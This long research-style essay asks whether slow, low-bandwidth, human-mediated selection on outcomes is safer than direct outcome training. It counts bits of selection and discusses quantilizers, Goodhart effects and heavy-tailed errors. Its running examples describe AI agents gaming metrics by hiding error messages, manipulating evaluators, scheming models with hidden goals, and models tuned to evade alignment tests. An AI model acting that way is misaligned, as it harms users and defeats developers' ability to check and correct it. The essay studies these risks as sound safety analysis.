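# Whether slow, low-bandwidth, human-mediated outcome pressure on AI systems is meaningfully safer

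## The claim that outcome pressure through people is safer

In AI training, *outcome supervision* rewards a system for final results, such as a program that passes its tests, a trade that makes money, or a customer who comes back. *Process supervision* rewards the system for proposing steps that a supervisor judges in advance to be sensible, whatever they later lead to. The choice affects safety because a system that learns from results can learn to produce good-looking results by means nobody wanted. Some researchers have therefore proposed process supervision for powerful systems, especially for long tasks whose consequences are hard to check.

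Schemes that avoid training AI systems directly on results rarely keep results out for long. The people who run them see how things turned out, then change what they approve of and which models they keep. This reintroduces outcome pressure, meaning any influence by which observed results change which behaviours survive or grow stronger. Critics think this defeats the purpose of the scheme. Defenders answer that the pressure is much less dangerous than training on results directly, because it is slow and weak and passes through human judgment.

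### A coding agent and its quarterly review

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, a language model that takes a customer's request and changes the customer's software in a series of steps. Before the agent carries out a step, a reviewer reads the proposal and uses written guidelines to score whether it addresses the request and whether a careful engineer would make the change. A training procedure, usually gradient descent, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that would have raised the score. If an approved step crashes a customer's server a week later, the crash doesn't affect the score. It would under outcome supervision, where the company waits for the job to end, measures how it went, and rewards or penalises the steps that led to that result.

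The developers do look at the crashes, once a quarter. They collect renewals, complaints and bug reports and use them to revise the reviewers' guidelines, for instance by asking for more weight on speed if customers found the software slow. They also compare how customers fared with each of eight candidate models, which they trained on slightly different recipes, then keep one and discard the rest.

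The *inner loop* is the training procedure, which updates parameters directly, perhaps many thousands of times between reviews, using only approval as feedback. The *outer loop* is the slower cycle in which someone inspects the results and changes the training, the standard of approval, or which model is kept. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar structure in firms and living things, where a slow outer test, such as bankruptcy or death, constrains a fast inner process that learns efficiently but may be learning the wrong thing. If a firm's only feedback is whether it went bankrupt, it gets one bit of information about billions of decisions, which is too little to identify the ones that caused the bankruptcy.

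Branwen treats the outer loop as the reliable one because bankruptcy is hard to dispute. The quarterly review is less reliable because it depends on renewals and complaints, and an agent can change those measures without improving what they are meant to track.

### The case for approving means

In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for process supervision. Ought, a research organisation, was building an AI research assistant at the time. They place systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. At the other, a training procedure adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result. People trust the first kind of system because they understand it. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they knew its modules and deployment plan,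 though they had not seen a series of similar telescopes succeed.

Ought's safety argument starts from the premise that nobody can write down a long-term objective such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it. Developers who train on results therefore use a measurable proxy, which does not fully separate what is good from what only seems good. As systems become more capable, more optimization goes into scoring well on the proxy. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is an easier route to a high score than doing the work, Ought expects the system to take that route eventually. Training without results avoids this because there is no measured result to game.

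Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general pattern that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimizes it. If the company trained its agent directly on the number of bug reports, the agent might learn to lower that number by fixing bugs, but it might also learn to lower it by suppressing the error messages that prompt customers to file reports.

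Stuhlmüller and Byun also see a gain in usefulness. A thirty-year forecast provides no outcome to train on for thirty years, but people can judge its reasoning today. However, both benefits depend on a condition they state at the outset, "If we don't need to look at outcomes", and the coding company does look at outcomes.

It is also unclear what counts as process. Gradient descent reinforces whatever wins the reviewers' approval, which may include persuasive reasons for poor steps. Byrnes (2023) writes in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that the label at first struck him as "almost a shell game", because supervisors see the AI's printed proposals but not the computation that produced them. He later settled on a narrower version, which he credits to Holden Karnofsky, that a training signal should never pass through a period in which the AI acts in the world and the consequences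 play out. The AI may think unobserved for hours between proposals, as long as it is cut off from the world during that time. This rule is meant to prevent success at acquiring money, influence or computing power from reinforcing the behaviour behind it. On this reading, process supervision restricts what may reach the parameters, and the coding agent's inner loop meets that restriction.

### How the review optimizes results after all

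The outer loop breaks the rule because the developers measured how the agent's actions affected customers, and those measurements determined which model stayed in service and what next quarter's reviewers would approve.

Suppose that two of the eight candidates have learned to hide error messages, through some accident of their recipes, and that the reviewers missed it. Customers of those two file fewer bug reports, so at the end of the quarter the two look better than the rest, and the developers keep one of them. The product now hides errors, even though no parameter update rewarded hiding them for its effect on customers. The habit can also spread through the guidelines. If the developers admire the winner's uncluttered error handling and recommend it to reviewers as good style, the inner loop will start to train the habit directly.

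Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats this kind of "developer iteration" as a selection pressure alongside reinforcement learning (training by reward), and one that past discussion has neglected. In their model, a pattern in an AI gains influence to the extent that it produces behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and a developer's choice of what to deploy is part of that selection. They see benefits as well as risks in developer iteration. By testing a model on something outside its training, developers can catch one that merely chases reward and then change the training, but the same tests can favour a model that is good at passing them.

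Ought expected mixtures of this kind. One of its examples is a business adviser that imitates actions human supervisors judged in advance to be good, then uses an opaque predictor of long-term metrics to choose among several actions that look about equally good. The coding company similarly chooses among whole models, using measured results instead of predicted ones.

### Three claims inside the reply

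Defenders can accept all of this. They reply with three claims about the kind of pressure the review applies, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

*The pressure is slow.* The review happens four times a year, while direct training can respond to a result almost immediately and repeat the cycle thousands of times before anyone looks. With the review, a bad habit has fewer chances to grow, and people have weeks to notice it.

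Outcome pressure through people carries few bits of information. A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question, so choosing which of eight models to keep conveys at most three bits. A training procedure that receives a graded score for every customer's job can take in far more information about what pays. It would be hard to build an elaborate scheme for deceiving customers through a few choices among ready-made models, unless one of the models already contained the scheme.

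*A person can understand a change and refuse it.* A developer who sees bug reports fall can read the code, find the missing error messages and reject the candidate. Gradient descent includes no such check. *MONA three month later* (2025) adopts a related principle, that feedback from the future should come only through paths a trusted human can understand and approve. MONA is a method that trains each step on a supervisor's forecast of its value. How much safety the person adds depends on what they can detect. The paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the usual remedy for misbehaviour, which is to notice it and change the reward.

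Outcome pressure can be slow, low-bandwidth or subject to human judgment without being all three. A script that picks the best-scoring candidate each quarter is slow and carries few bits, but involves no judgment. A yearly retraining run on every customer record is even slower, but carries an enormous amount of information. A developer who reads complaints every morning and rewrites the guidelines by noon applies judgment, but the pressure is fast and carries a lot of information. If the safety comes from slowness, a weekly review would reduce it. If it comes from low bandwidth, comparing more candidates would reduce it. If it comes from people's ability to refuse, the company should worry most about letting software make the choice.

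### Safer than what, and against which harms

The relevant comparison is with direct training on results, in which the same renewals and bug reports feed straight into the same agent's inner loop. A company that never looked at results would be a poor benchmark because, although it would escape outcome pressure, it would never learn that its agent was crashing servers. The difference in safety is *meaningful* only if it is large enough to change what a careful developer would be willing to deploy and lasts beyond the first few reviews.

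The most familiar of these harms is gaming a measure, and the hidden error messages are an example. For this harm, the claim that outcome pressure is safer when it passes through people seems quite plausible at first, since sophisticated gaming normally takes many rounds of trial and reward to develop.

Manipulation of evaluators is different, because pressure to win approval encourages it even when results play no part. Byrnes expects an AI that learns from audits to give increasingly elaborate explanations of its proposals, until they become manipulative, or outright disinformation where the auditors cannot check them. He still considers this much less bad than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape. The quarterly review gives the AI a reason to impress the developers too, who judge it by customer results.

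A model may also have a hidden bad goal that nobody intended, and behave well in the meantime because good behaviour gets it deployed. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a model a schemer. In their analysis, process supervision makes no difference to how strongly training selects for schemers. A schemer wants to be selected, so a competent one will produce whatever is being judged, whether that is approved steps or good results. Byrnes also thinks process supervision leaves hidden goals largely untouched, but for a different reason. An AI that predicts its auditors well will form expectations about the future, because the auditors have them, and it may come to care about the future it expects. If either account is right, a weak and slow outer loop could reduce the gaming of measures compared with direct training and still do very little about hidden goals.

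Byrnes also compares AIs with human employees. Even a lazy employee who doesn't care about the mission knows that a performance review is coming in two months and takes some account of it. An AI under strict process supervision should care only about how its next proposal will look, and not about any later consequences. The coding agent's inner loop trains it towards this short-term focus. But its outer loop keeps whichever candidate did best at the review, and that might well be a candidate that takes account of the review, as the employee does.

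### How small is a small amount

Ought says "we're likely in good shape" if most systems are largely process-based, with "small amounts of outcome-based optimization", when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the economy. Three bits a quarter seems to qualify as a small amount, but Ought doesn't put a number on "small" or explain what goes wrong when the amount is somewhat larger.

A small amount of outcome pressure may not stay small. Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves describe training on results as an attractor, a state that systems slide into and seldom leave. Adjusting all of a system's parts together can nearly always improve it on a given metric, but after enough of this the parts no longer mean anything separately. They hoped that process-based systems might also be an attractor, because a component inside such a system would reject a change that blurred the roles of the parts if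 its only merit was better results. They admitted that this attractor looked much narrower.

Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the essay, did not believe in the attractor. He asked why the people who maintain the system would install such a component when, in any concrete deployment, they "would face strong pressure to optimize end-to-end for the outcome metric". He was not addressing the concession about small amounts, but the same doubt applies to it. The coding company's position gives it no reason to prefer eight candidates to eighty, or a quarterly review to a weekly one, and each increase is cheap and likely to please customers.

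Vendrov thought some pressures also favor process-based systems. A robot arm built from a general vision network and a general action network can be cheaper because it shares training costs with many other products, and the two networks keep their separate meanings. Maintainers also have reason to worry about how a system tuned to one metric will behave in unfamiliar conditions. But Vendrov was unsure that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. He thought that if he knew what outcome a system had been optimized for, and in what environment, he could probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. In that case, scarce human attention might be better spent on specifying the outcome.

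The strength of this pressure depends on how much process supervision reduces performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that models did significantly better on mathematics under process supervision, even when judged by final results. OpenAI also warned that when a safer method does reduce performance, pressure to deploy the most capable model may hinder the method's adoption. Byrnes expects the reduction to be very large for systems capable enough to be dangerous. His example is an AI that is designing an aircraft and proposes asking a bolt supplier about the tempering temperature of its steel. The idea may be excellent, but an auditor who has not worked on the project cannot pick it out from a thousand proposals that look as good, so approval gives the AI no reason to prefer it. A company in this position would find out at its quarterly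 review, when it saw that customers preferred a competitor's agent, and the easiest remedy would be to let results count for more.

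## Counting how much selection a human choice applies

The figure of three bits for a choice among eight models comes from a general measure of how small a target a process hits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed it in *Optimization* (2008) for minds and for processes that behave like minds. The calculation starts with the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the process's own preferences, as the outcome it reached. The power of the process in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. Each halving of the share adds a bit, so an outcome in the best eighth corresponds to three bits and one in the best millionth to about twenty.

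The share depends on a baseline, which a follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, describes as the probability of each outcome in the absence of optimization. For the coding company, the natural baseline is the range of models its recipes would produce if nobody looked at customer results. If the baseline were instead all possible parameter settings, any model that can write code would score an enormous number of bits, but ordinary training supplied nearly all of those before the review began.

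Yudkowsky's measure rates outcomes, which can be lucky. Someone who picks a model at random has a one in eight chance of landing in the best eighth, and would then score three bits without having selected anything. A commenter on the follow-up post similarly complained that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. It makes more sense to judge an outer loop by its procedure, so *bits of selection* here means the base-2 logarithm of how narrow a choice the procedure makes.

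### Pass marks and the best of eight

The simplest case is a pass/fail test. If a fraction q of candidates pass and the developers keep only those, each passing model's share of the pool grows by a factor of 1/q, and the test applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection. A test that one in four candidates passes applies two bits, and a test that nine in ten pass applies about 0.15.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof for a procedure that keeps drawing candidates until one clears the threshold. If each candidate has probability q of clearing it, this takes 1/q draws on average, so each further bit of selection doubles the number of candidates somebody has to produce and test. Twenty bits would take about a million candidates. When each candidate is a separately trained model, cost alone keeps the number low.

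In the quarterly review, the developers keep whichever of N models did best, with no pass mark. This choice has N possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂ N bits of information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same limit for a choice among finished training runs, which is three bits for eight runs.

Researchers often quote a lower figure for the best of N, and one short calculation gives both figures. We can rank all the models that the recipes could produce by how well customers would fare with them, and let u be the share of models that a given model beats. For a model drawn at random, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives N·u^(N−1), which is how many times as likely a model at rank u is to win the comparison as to be picked in a single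 random draw. With eight candidates, this factor is 8 at the top of the ranking and 1/16 at the median. Its largest value, N, is the maximum amplification, which corresponds to three bits for eight candidates.

Most winners sit somewhat below the top, so selection favours the typical winner by less than a factor of eight. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For N candidates, the divergence is ln N − (N−1)/N nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. For eight candidates, this is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2 nats (1.7 bits).

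Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because it assumes that the candidates are all different. Their counterexample is a system with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Drawing more samples makes it almost certain that the better output is chosen. The divergence never exceeds one bit, but the formula's value grows without limit. If the coding company's recipes could produce only two kinds of model, in equal numbers, choosing the best of eight would apply about 0.96 bits of selection on average, and choosing the best of eight thousand would apply hardly any more. The formula is accurate when the same candidate is unlikely to turn up twice.

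The maximum is the better figure for safety. A rare bad property may be what puts a candidate on top, as hidden error messages did for the coding agent, and the average then understates how strongly the review favours that property. The amplification bound also depends on the maximum. Under that bound, k bits of selection can make a property at most 2^k times as likely as its base rate.

### Three years of reviews and one training run

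Four reviews a year for three years make twelve choices, which apply at most 36 bits of selection (about 21 if one adds up the averages). Thirty-six bits is less than a five-letter word takes up in a plain text file. The twelve choices may not add up to a single 36-bit push in one direction. The count leaves out the reviewers' approvals in the inner loop, which may run to millions of bits but don't depend on how things turned out for customers.

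If the company trained directly on results, far more information would reach the model. In reinforcement learning, an *episode* is one complete attempt at a task. When the reward is pass or fail, an episode carries at most one bit, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out that it carries a full bit only if the model succeeds about half the time. A result that was nearly certain in advance carries little information, so at a 99 per cent success rate an episode carries about 0.08 bits.

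But training runs contain a great many episodes. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, assumes one bit per attempt and counts 320,000 bits for one of the company's own mathematics runs, which had roughly 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each. The same method gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At twelve bits a year, the coding company's reviews would take more than 400,000 years to convey that many bits.

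The estimates behind that ratio were meant to show how little information reinforcement learning provides, not to measure a safety margin. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text (a word or part of a word), and the Oxford initiative estimates that it gets about three bits from each token for most of that time. Reinforcement learning on the longest tasks may yield less than one bit per million tokens the model writes. If fewer bits simply meant less danger, training on results would be safer than pretraining. But advocates of process supervision worry about training on results because of what those few bits reward.

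All these figures are also upper limits. The Oxford initiative warns that a training method may fall well short of its limit, and that a higher limit doesn't guarantee that a model learns more. It adds that the value of information depends on its content, since knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful for that task, while much of the text on the internet has little value.

### What the choice among eight leaves out

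The 36 bits cover only the decisions about which model to keep. The developers also rewrite the reviewers' guidelines, and text can carry much more information than a choice among eight models. The Oxford initiative's figures for tokens allow a rough estimate. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes some 16 bits, or about 11 if you know how common each token is, and about 3 if you also know the preceding text. At 3 bits a token, twelve tokens of new guideline, or perhaps nine words, can carry as much information as three years of choices among models. A 500-word revision could carry around 2,000 bits.

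Some of those bits may not come from results, since the developers could have written parts of the guideline without seeing any complaints. What the developers saw limits how many bits can come from results. *A Leakage Bound for Confidence Sets after Black-Box Selection* (2026) shows this for statisticians who look at their data before deciding what to estimate. If they see only a coarse summary, their selection can't carry more information about the data than the summary did. Similarly, someone who knows only which of eight models customers liked best can put at most three bits about customers into a guideline, however long it is. For someone who has read several hundred incident reports, the main limit is the length of the guideline.

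A table of scores carries more information than the choice it leads to. If each of the eight models gets a customer score from 0 to 99, the table can convey up to 53 bits in a single quarter, more than twelve choices would on their own. The extra bits apply pressure only if somebody uses them, for example to decide which recipes to try next. Mao and colleagues similarly caution that their own count of three bits leaves out any scores people report and any choices they made earlier about how to run the experiment.

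A company that wanted to keep outcome pressure low could cut its candidates from eight to four, but this would remove only one bit of selection each quarter. It would do much better to restrict what the people who write the guidelines can read, though it would then know less about how the agent fails.

The developers' earlier experiments count as well. Suppose they started with 200 recipes and dropped 192 after short trials with customers, leaving the eight finalists. If they drew up the whole list in advance, they have in effect chosen one model out of 200, which is 7.6 bits instead of three. If they used each trial to decide what to try next, the count can be far higher. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) gives a way to count this for language models that search for better programs. For each round, it takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages the search could have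 received, then adds up the rounds. When the only possible messages are "promote" and "reject", each trial leaks one bit whichever message comes back, because a rejection also steers the next attempt. Two hundred such trials leak 200 bits, even if the company keeps only one model. Recipes that the developers drop for reasons unrelated to results, such as a crashed training run, add nothing.

There is also evidence that much of this selection favours lucky models rather than better ones. *Which Leakage Types Matter* (2026) examined what happens when people choose a model by its score on the test data. Across 2,047 datasets, this was the most widespread problem of its kind that the study found, and it inflated the reported score by 0.04 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a dataset of median size, with about 1,900 examples, the study attributes roughly 90 per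 cent of the effect of trying ten configurations to noise and the rest to real differences between models, though the split depends on an assumption about how to measure noise. If the coding company's eight models are much alike and its customer data are noisy, most of its three bits of selection may only identify the luckiest model. In that case the review puts less pressure on behaviour than the count suggests, and the developers learn less from it than they think.

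### Small choices that change a lot

Bits measure how narrow a choice was, not how much behaviour changed as a result or how much the change matters. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a switch whose position determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it takes one bit.

An experiment by Mao and colleagues illustrates the same point with real models. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later. They trained each version sixteen times on the same stored answers to mathematics problems, rewarding answers at random, regardless of whether they were right. When trained on answers written by the earlier version, the later version started at 13.5 per cent accuracy and improved by only 4.5 percentage points on average, but its best run finished at 80 per cent. Someone who kept only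 that run would have applied at most four bits of selection and ended up with a model that behaves very differently from the average one.

Very small changes to a model can also have large effects. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust thirteen numbers in a model with about seven billion parameters. Its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent. The thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, about six times the coding company's three-year total. Training a single 16-bit number still improved performance by about 4 per cent. These figures somewhat understate the information involved, since Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates at each size and kept the best. They also suspect that models of this family may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which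 would leave less for reinforcement learning to teach.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, offers an explanation. Pretraining supplies many bits, but most concern the wording of texts and have little to do with any particular task. A pass/fail reward supplies very few bits, all about success at the task, so a small, well-aimed change to the parameters can greatly change what the model does. According to the essay, this works only when the desired behaviour is within a few bits of the model's existing abilities, so reinforcement learning could not teach a language from scratch this way.

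The earlier version of OLMo-2 illustrates that limit. It trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. Picking the best of its sixteen runs would also have applied up to four bits of selection, and the best run finished at 9.5 per cent.

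## What weak selection guarantees and where the guarantee fails

Picking the best of sixteen runs could not make the earlier version of OLMo-2 good at math, because none of the runs came close. Defenders of human-mediated outcome pressure rely on the same limit to keep out flaws. If almost no candidate has a dangerous habit, a few bits of selection can't make that habit likely in the selected model.

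The limit follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let q be the fraction of candidates that survive a selection, and let P(bad) be the base rate of some bad property, meaning how often it occurs among candidates before any selection. Candidates that are both bad and selected can't outnumber the bad ones, so

P(bad | selected) = P(bad and selected) / q ≤ P(bad) / q.

A selection of k bits keeps a fraction q = 2^−k of the candidates, so it can raise the rate of a flaw to at most 2^k times the base rate. The same bound holds when developers keep the best of eight candidates with no pass mark, because the winner can have the flaw only if at least one of the eight has it, and the chance of that is at most eight times the base rate. If one candidate in a million hides error messages, the chance that the product chosen each quarter does so is at most eight in a million.

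The bound holds however the developers choose. Even if they measured the wrong thing, misread the complaints, or deliberately sought the flaw, they couldn't pick a flawed model from a set that contains none. The bound also covers flaws that nobody has thought of, which is a large part of its appeal.

Statisticians use the same inequality. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers analysts who look at their data before deciding which analysis to run. Suppose any analysis fixed in advance would mislead on at most a fraction β of datasets. If everything the analyst learned from the data fits into k bits, the analyst could have ended up running at most 2^k different analyses, so the chance that the chosen one misleads is at most 2^k·β. The proof needs no assumption about the data, and it holds even when each look at the data depends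 on what the last one showed.

Dwork and colleagues warn that mutual information measures only how much a choice reveals about the data on average. By their formula, three bits of it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to as much as 7.5 per cent. Suppose the coding company tests a million candidates in one quarter out of fourteen and picks a model at random in the rest. That averages less than 1.5 bits a quarter, yet if customers reward a one-in-a-million flaw, the company would end up with it in about one quarter in twenty-two. A cap on outcome pressure therefore has to hold in every review, including the one after a bad quarter, and not just on average.

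### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a design for AI agents on this inequality. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction, whereas a maximizer takes whichever action scores highest. Picking from the top 10 per cent makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of acting on the base distribution directly. For the top 1 per cent, the factor is a hundred.

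Because the result concerns expected harm, it accounts for both how bad a flaw is and how common it is, and the designers don't need to be able to specify the harm. The same is true of picking the best of eight candidates. If a randomly chosen candidate would do $1,000 of hidden damage a quarter on average, the winner would do at most $8,000 on average.

Taylor also showed that no other strategy does better under the same limit on harm. On average, the best of eight candidates beats about 89 per cent of the models the recipes can produce, while a random pick from the top eighth beats about 94 per cent, with the same eightfold limit on any harm. The company could therefore do slightly better at no extra risk by setting a pass mark that one model in eight clears and keeping the first that does, which also takes eight candidates on average.

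According to MIRI, the guarantee depends heavily on the base distribution, and quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) makes this last condition precise. It splits what a designer wants into an explicit reward, which the system receives, and an implicit remainder that nobody wrote down. The guarantee requires the human demonstrations to do well enough on the implicit part on average, and a limit on how much good the implicit part can do. Without that limit, a few superb demonstrations might be making up for many harmful ones, and selection on the explicit reward might keep the harmful ones and drop the superb ones. Plain imitation of all the demonstrations then has the better guarantee.

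Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball table. In all three, a system trained to maximize a flawed reward gamed it, and the quantilizers did better. One quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were networks trained to approximate the ideal selection, and the approximation adds errors. The quarterly review avoids those errors because it keeps one of the models it tested.

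### How far the winner's score can mislead

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, because noise helped make it the highest. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved that this overstatement is at most σ√(2I) on average, where σ measures the noise in each score and I is the mutual information, in nats, between the noise and the choice. For a choice among eight models, I is at most ln 8, or about 2.08, so the limit is about 2σ. If noise typically shifts each model's customer score by three points, the highest score is at most about six points too high on average.

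The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching only about 3.7σ for 800. Scoring each model on four times as many independent customers halves σ. If the company chooses with one group of customers and measures the winner with another, I drops to zero, and so does the bias.

The same bound applies to errors that aren't due to luck. Let σ instead measure how much the candidates differ in the points they gain from tricks such as hiding errors. The best of eight then gains at most about 2σ more from tricks than the average candidate. Training directly on the score has no comparable limit, because it can push a model well outside the range of tricks that the recipes would have produced. However, Russo and Zou's bound doesn't limit how much the average candidate gains from tricks, which may already be a great deal. It also requires thin tails, meaning that extreme errors are about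 as rare as in a normal distribution.

### Discarding failures and training against them

These bounds assume that the test results never influence how the candidates are made. Alignment researchers have debated an argument that shows how much the bounds depend on this assumption. Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an AI, and 10 per cent of the resulting models would be aligned, meaning that they have the goals their developers intended. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to evade, because a tiny change to the parameters of any misaligned model that fails would produce a misaligned model that passes.

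If the developers save the test for the end, discard every model that fails and train another from a random idea on the list, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model that passes is aligned. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass, so half of the models that pass are aligned, compared with a tenth of all the models. The developers need to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes, which amounts to about 2.5 bits of selection.

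Now suppose the training objective also penalises failing the test. The argument's proponent thinks the chance of an aligned model probably stays at 10 per cent, because training would make the tiny change that turns a detectable misaligned model into an undetectable one. Every model would then pass. He concedes that he can't prove this, since nobody can be sure how an extra penalty alters the path training takes.

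When the developers resample, they discard the models that fail the test without changing the ones that remain, so a misaligned model evades the test only by accident, at the 10 per cent rate the test allows. Gradient descent instead changes a model's parameters in whatever direction reduces the penalty, which leads to an evasion if one is closer than a real improvement. Similarly, someone who wants to reward French speakers can stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence. If they advertise the sentence and the prize beforehand, most of the winners will have used a translation app.

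*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that keeping the best of several samples never returns anything the original system couldn't have produced. The chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the system produces it and on the number of samples.

Real outer loops differ from pure resampling, as the argument's proponent also says. Developers use old scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score rather than any passing score. Each habit moves the outer loop somewhat closer to training on the test.

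A published reply rejects the general lesson that developers should always keep a good test out of training. It uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the odds that a passing model is aligned equal the base odds multiplied by the test's likelihood ratio (the pass rate of aligned models divided by that of misaligned ones). In the original example, base odds of 1 to 9 and a ratio of 9 give even odds. Training against the test might reduce the ratio to 1, so that a pass would no longer be evidence of alignment. But if the same training raised the base rate from 10 per cent to 60, the developers would still be better off, because a passing model would have a 60 per cent chance of being aligned instead of 50.

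This could happen because tests are sometimes harder to evade early in training. A weak model may be able to pass only by becoming more like what the test is designed to find. If its values persist, the finished model may be more likely to be aligned, even though it could by then fool the test. The reply adds that the closeness of evasive models doesn't determine what training will do, because the rest of the training objective may already favour or disfavour them. A company that can afford only one very large training run also can't discard failures, so it needs a high base rate more than it needs an unspoiled test.

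The reply is right that neither policy is always better. But in the original example, training would have to raise the base odds more than ninefold to make up for ruining the test, and the developers would then have no good way to check whether it had. A more attractive option, which the reply suggests, is to use good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas work. The test then doesn't directly shape the model's parameters, although its results still influence what the developers try next.

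### Common flaws, shared causes and weak tests

If the base rate is one in a million, a chance of eight in a million is reassuringly low, but the chance quickly stops being low as the base rate rises. The last column below gives the chance that at least one of eight independent candidates has the flaw. If the flaw always puts a candidate on top, this is also the chance that the winner has it.

| Base rate of the flaw | Ceiling of eight times the base rate | Chance that at least one of eight has it |
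|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8 in a million | 8 in a million |
| 1% | 8% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 80% | 57% |
| 25% | no limit | 90% |

If a quarter of the company's recipes produce models that hide errors, and hiding errors wins reviews, three bits of selection are nearly enough to guarantee a bad product. The inner loop also sets that base rate. If reviewers keep approving persuasive explanations for poor steps, persuasiveness will be common among the candidates before anyone looks at customer outcomes. The amplification bound gives real protection against accidents of training but very little against habits that the approval process encourages.

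Candidates may also share a cause of failure. The company's eight models probably start from the same pretrained model and have the same reviewers. The amplification bound still holds, because adding up eight small probabilities doesn't require independence, and selection can't amplify a flaw that all eight candidates have or all eight lack. But a shared cause of failure makes discarding failed candidates less useful.

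If the 10 per cent in the example above means a one in ten chance that every idea on the list works and a nine in ten chance that none does, developers who keep trying until a model passes have only a 10 per cent chance of ending up with an aligned one. Some model will always pass eventually, because one misaligned model in ten does. The developers can better judge a model that passes by counting the failures before it, since each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. A model that passes at the first attempt has an even chance of being aligned. After one failure the chance is 10 per cent, and after two it is about 1 per cent. Developers who ignore the earlier failures will therefore be far too confident that the model is aligned.

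Independence is probably partial, and its degree is hard to estimate from inside one company. Different recipes from one team are poor evidence of independence, since the same people with the same blind spots wrote them all.

A weak test limits what selection can achieve, however many models the company trains. In an example from the argument for discarding failures, 1 per cent of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, so only about 2 per cent of the models that pass are aligned. Suppose the company instead used seven weak tests, each of which passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 45 per cent of misaligned ones. If the tests' errors were independent, about 56 per cent of the models that passed all seven would be aligned, but the company would have to train about 118 models on average to find one that passed. The errors would probably not be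 independent for a model that deliberately conceals its goals, since whatever gets it past one test is likely to help with the next.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially. The largest of several heavy-tailed errors can be far larger than the rest. When errors are normally distributed, going from eight candidates to 800 slightly more than doubles the expected size of the largest error. If errors follow a power law in which errors twice as large are a quarter as common, the expected largest error grows about tenfold, and Russo and Zou's bound no longer applies.

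*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a measured score as the sum of a true value V and an error X, with developers keeping only candidates that score above a threshold t. If V and X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average V of the kept candidates falls back to its pre-selection level as t rises. This happens because an extremely high score then nearly always comes from one huge error, which carries no information about V. If X has a thin enough tail and V has no upper limit, the average instead grows without limit.

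They also examined the usual method of keeping a trained system close to its starting model, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. When errors are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high score with a divergence close to zero. For example, suppose the starting model makes an error above 1,000 points one time in a billion. A trained system that makes such an error one time in a hundred adds at least ten points to its average score, and its divergence from the starting model can be only about 0.2 bits.

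A choice among eight can't raise the probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred. That is a ten-million-fold increase, which requires at least 23 bits by the amplification bound. So the bound on how likely a flaw is to win still holds under heavy tails. But heavy tails make the average divergence a poor measure of weak pressure, and they remove the limit on how large the winner's error may be.

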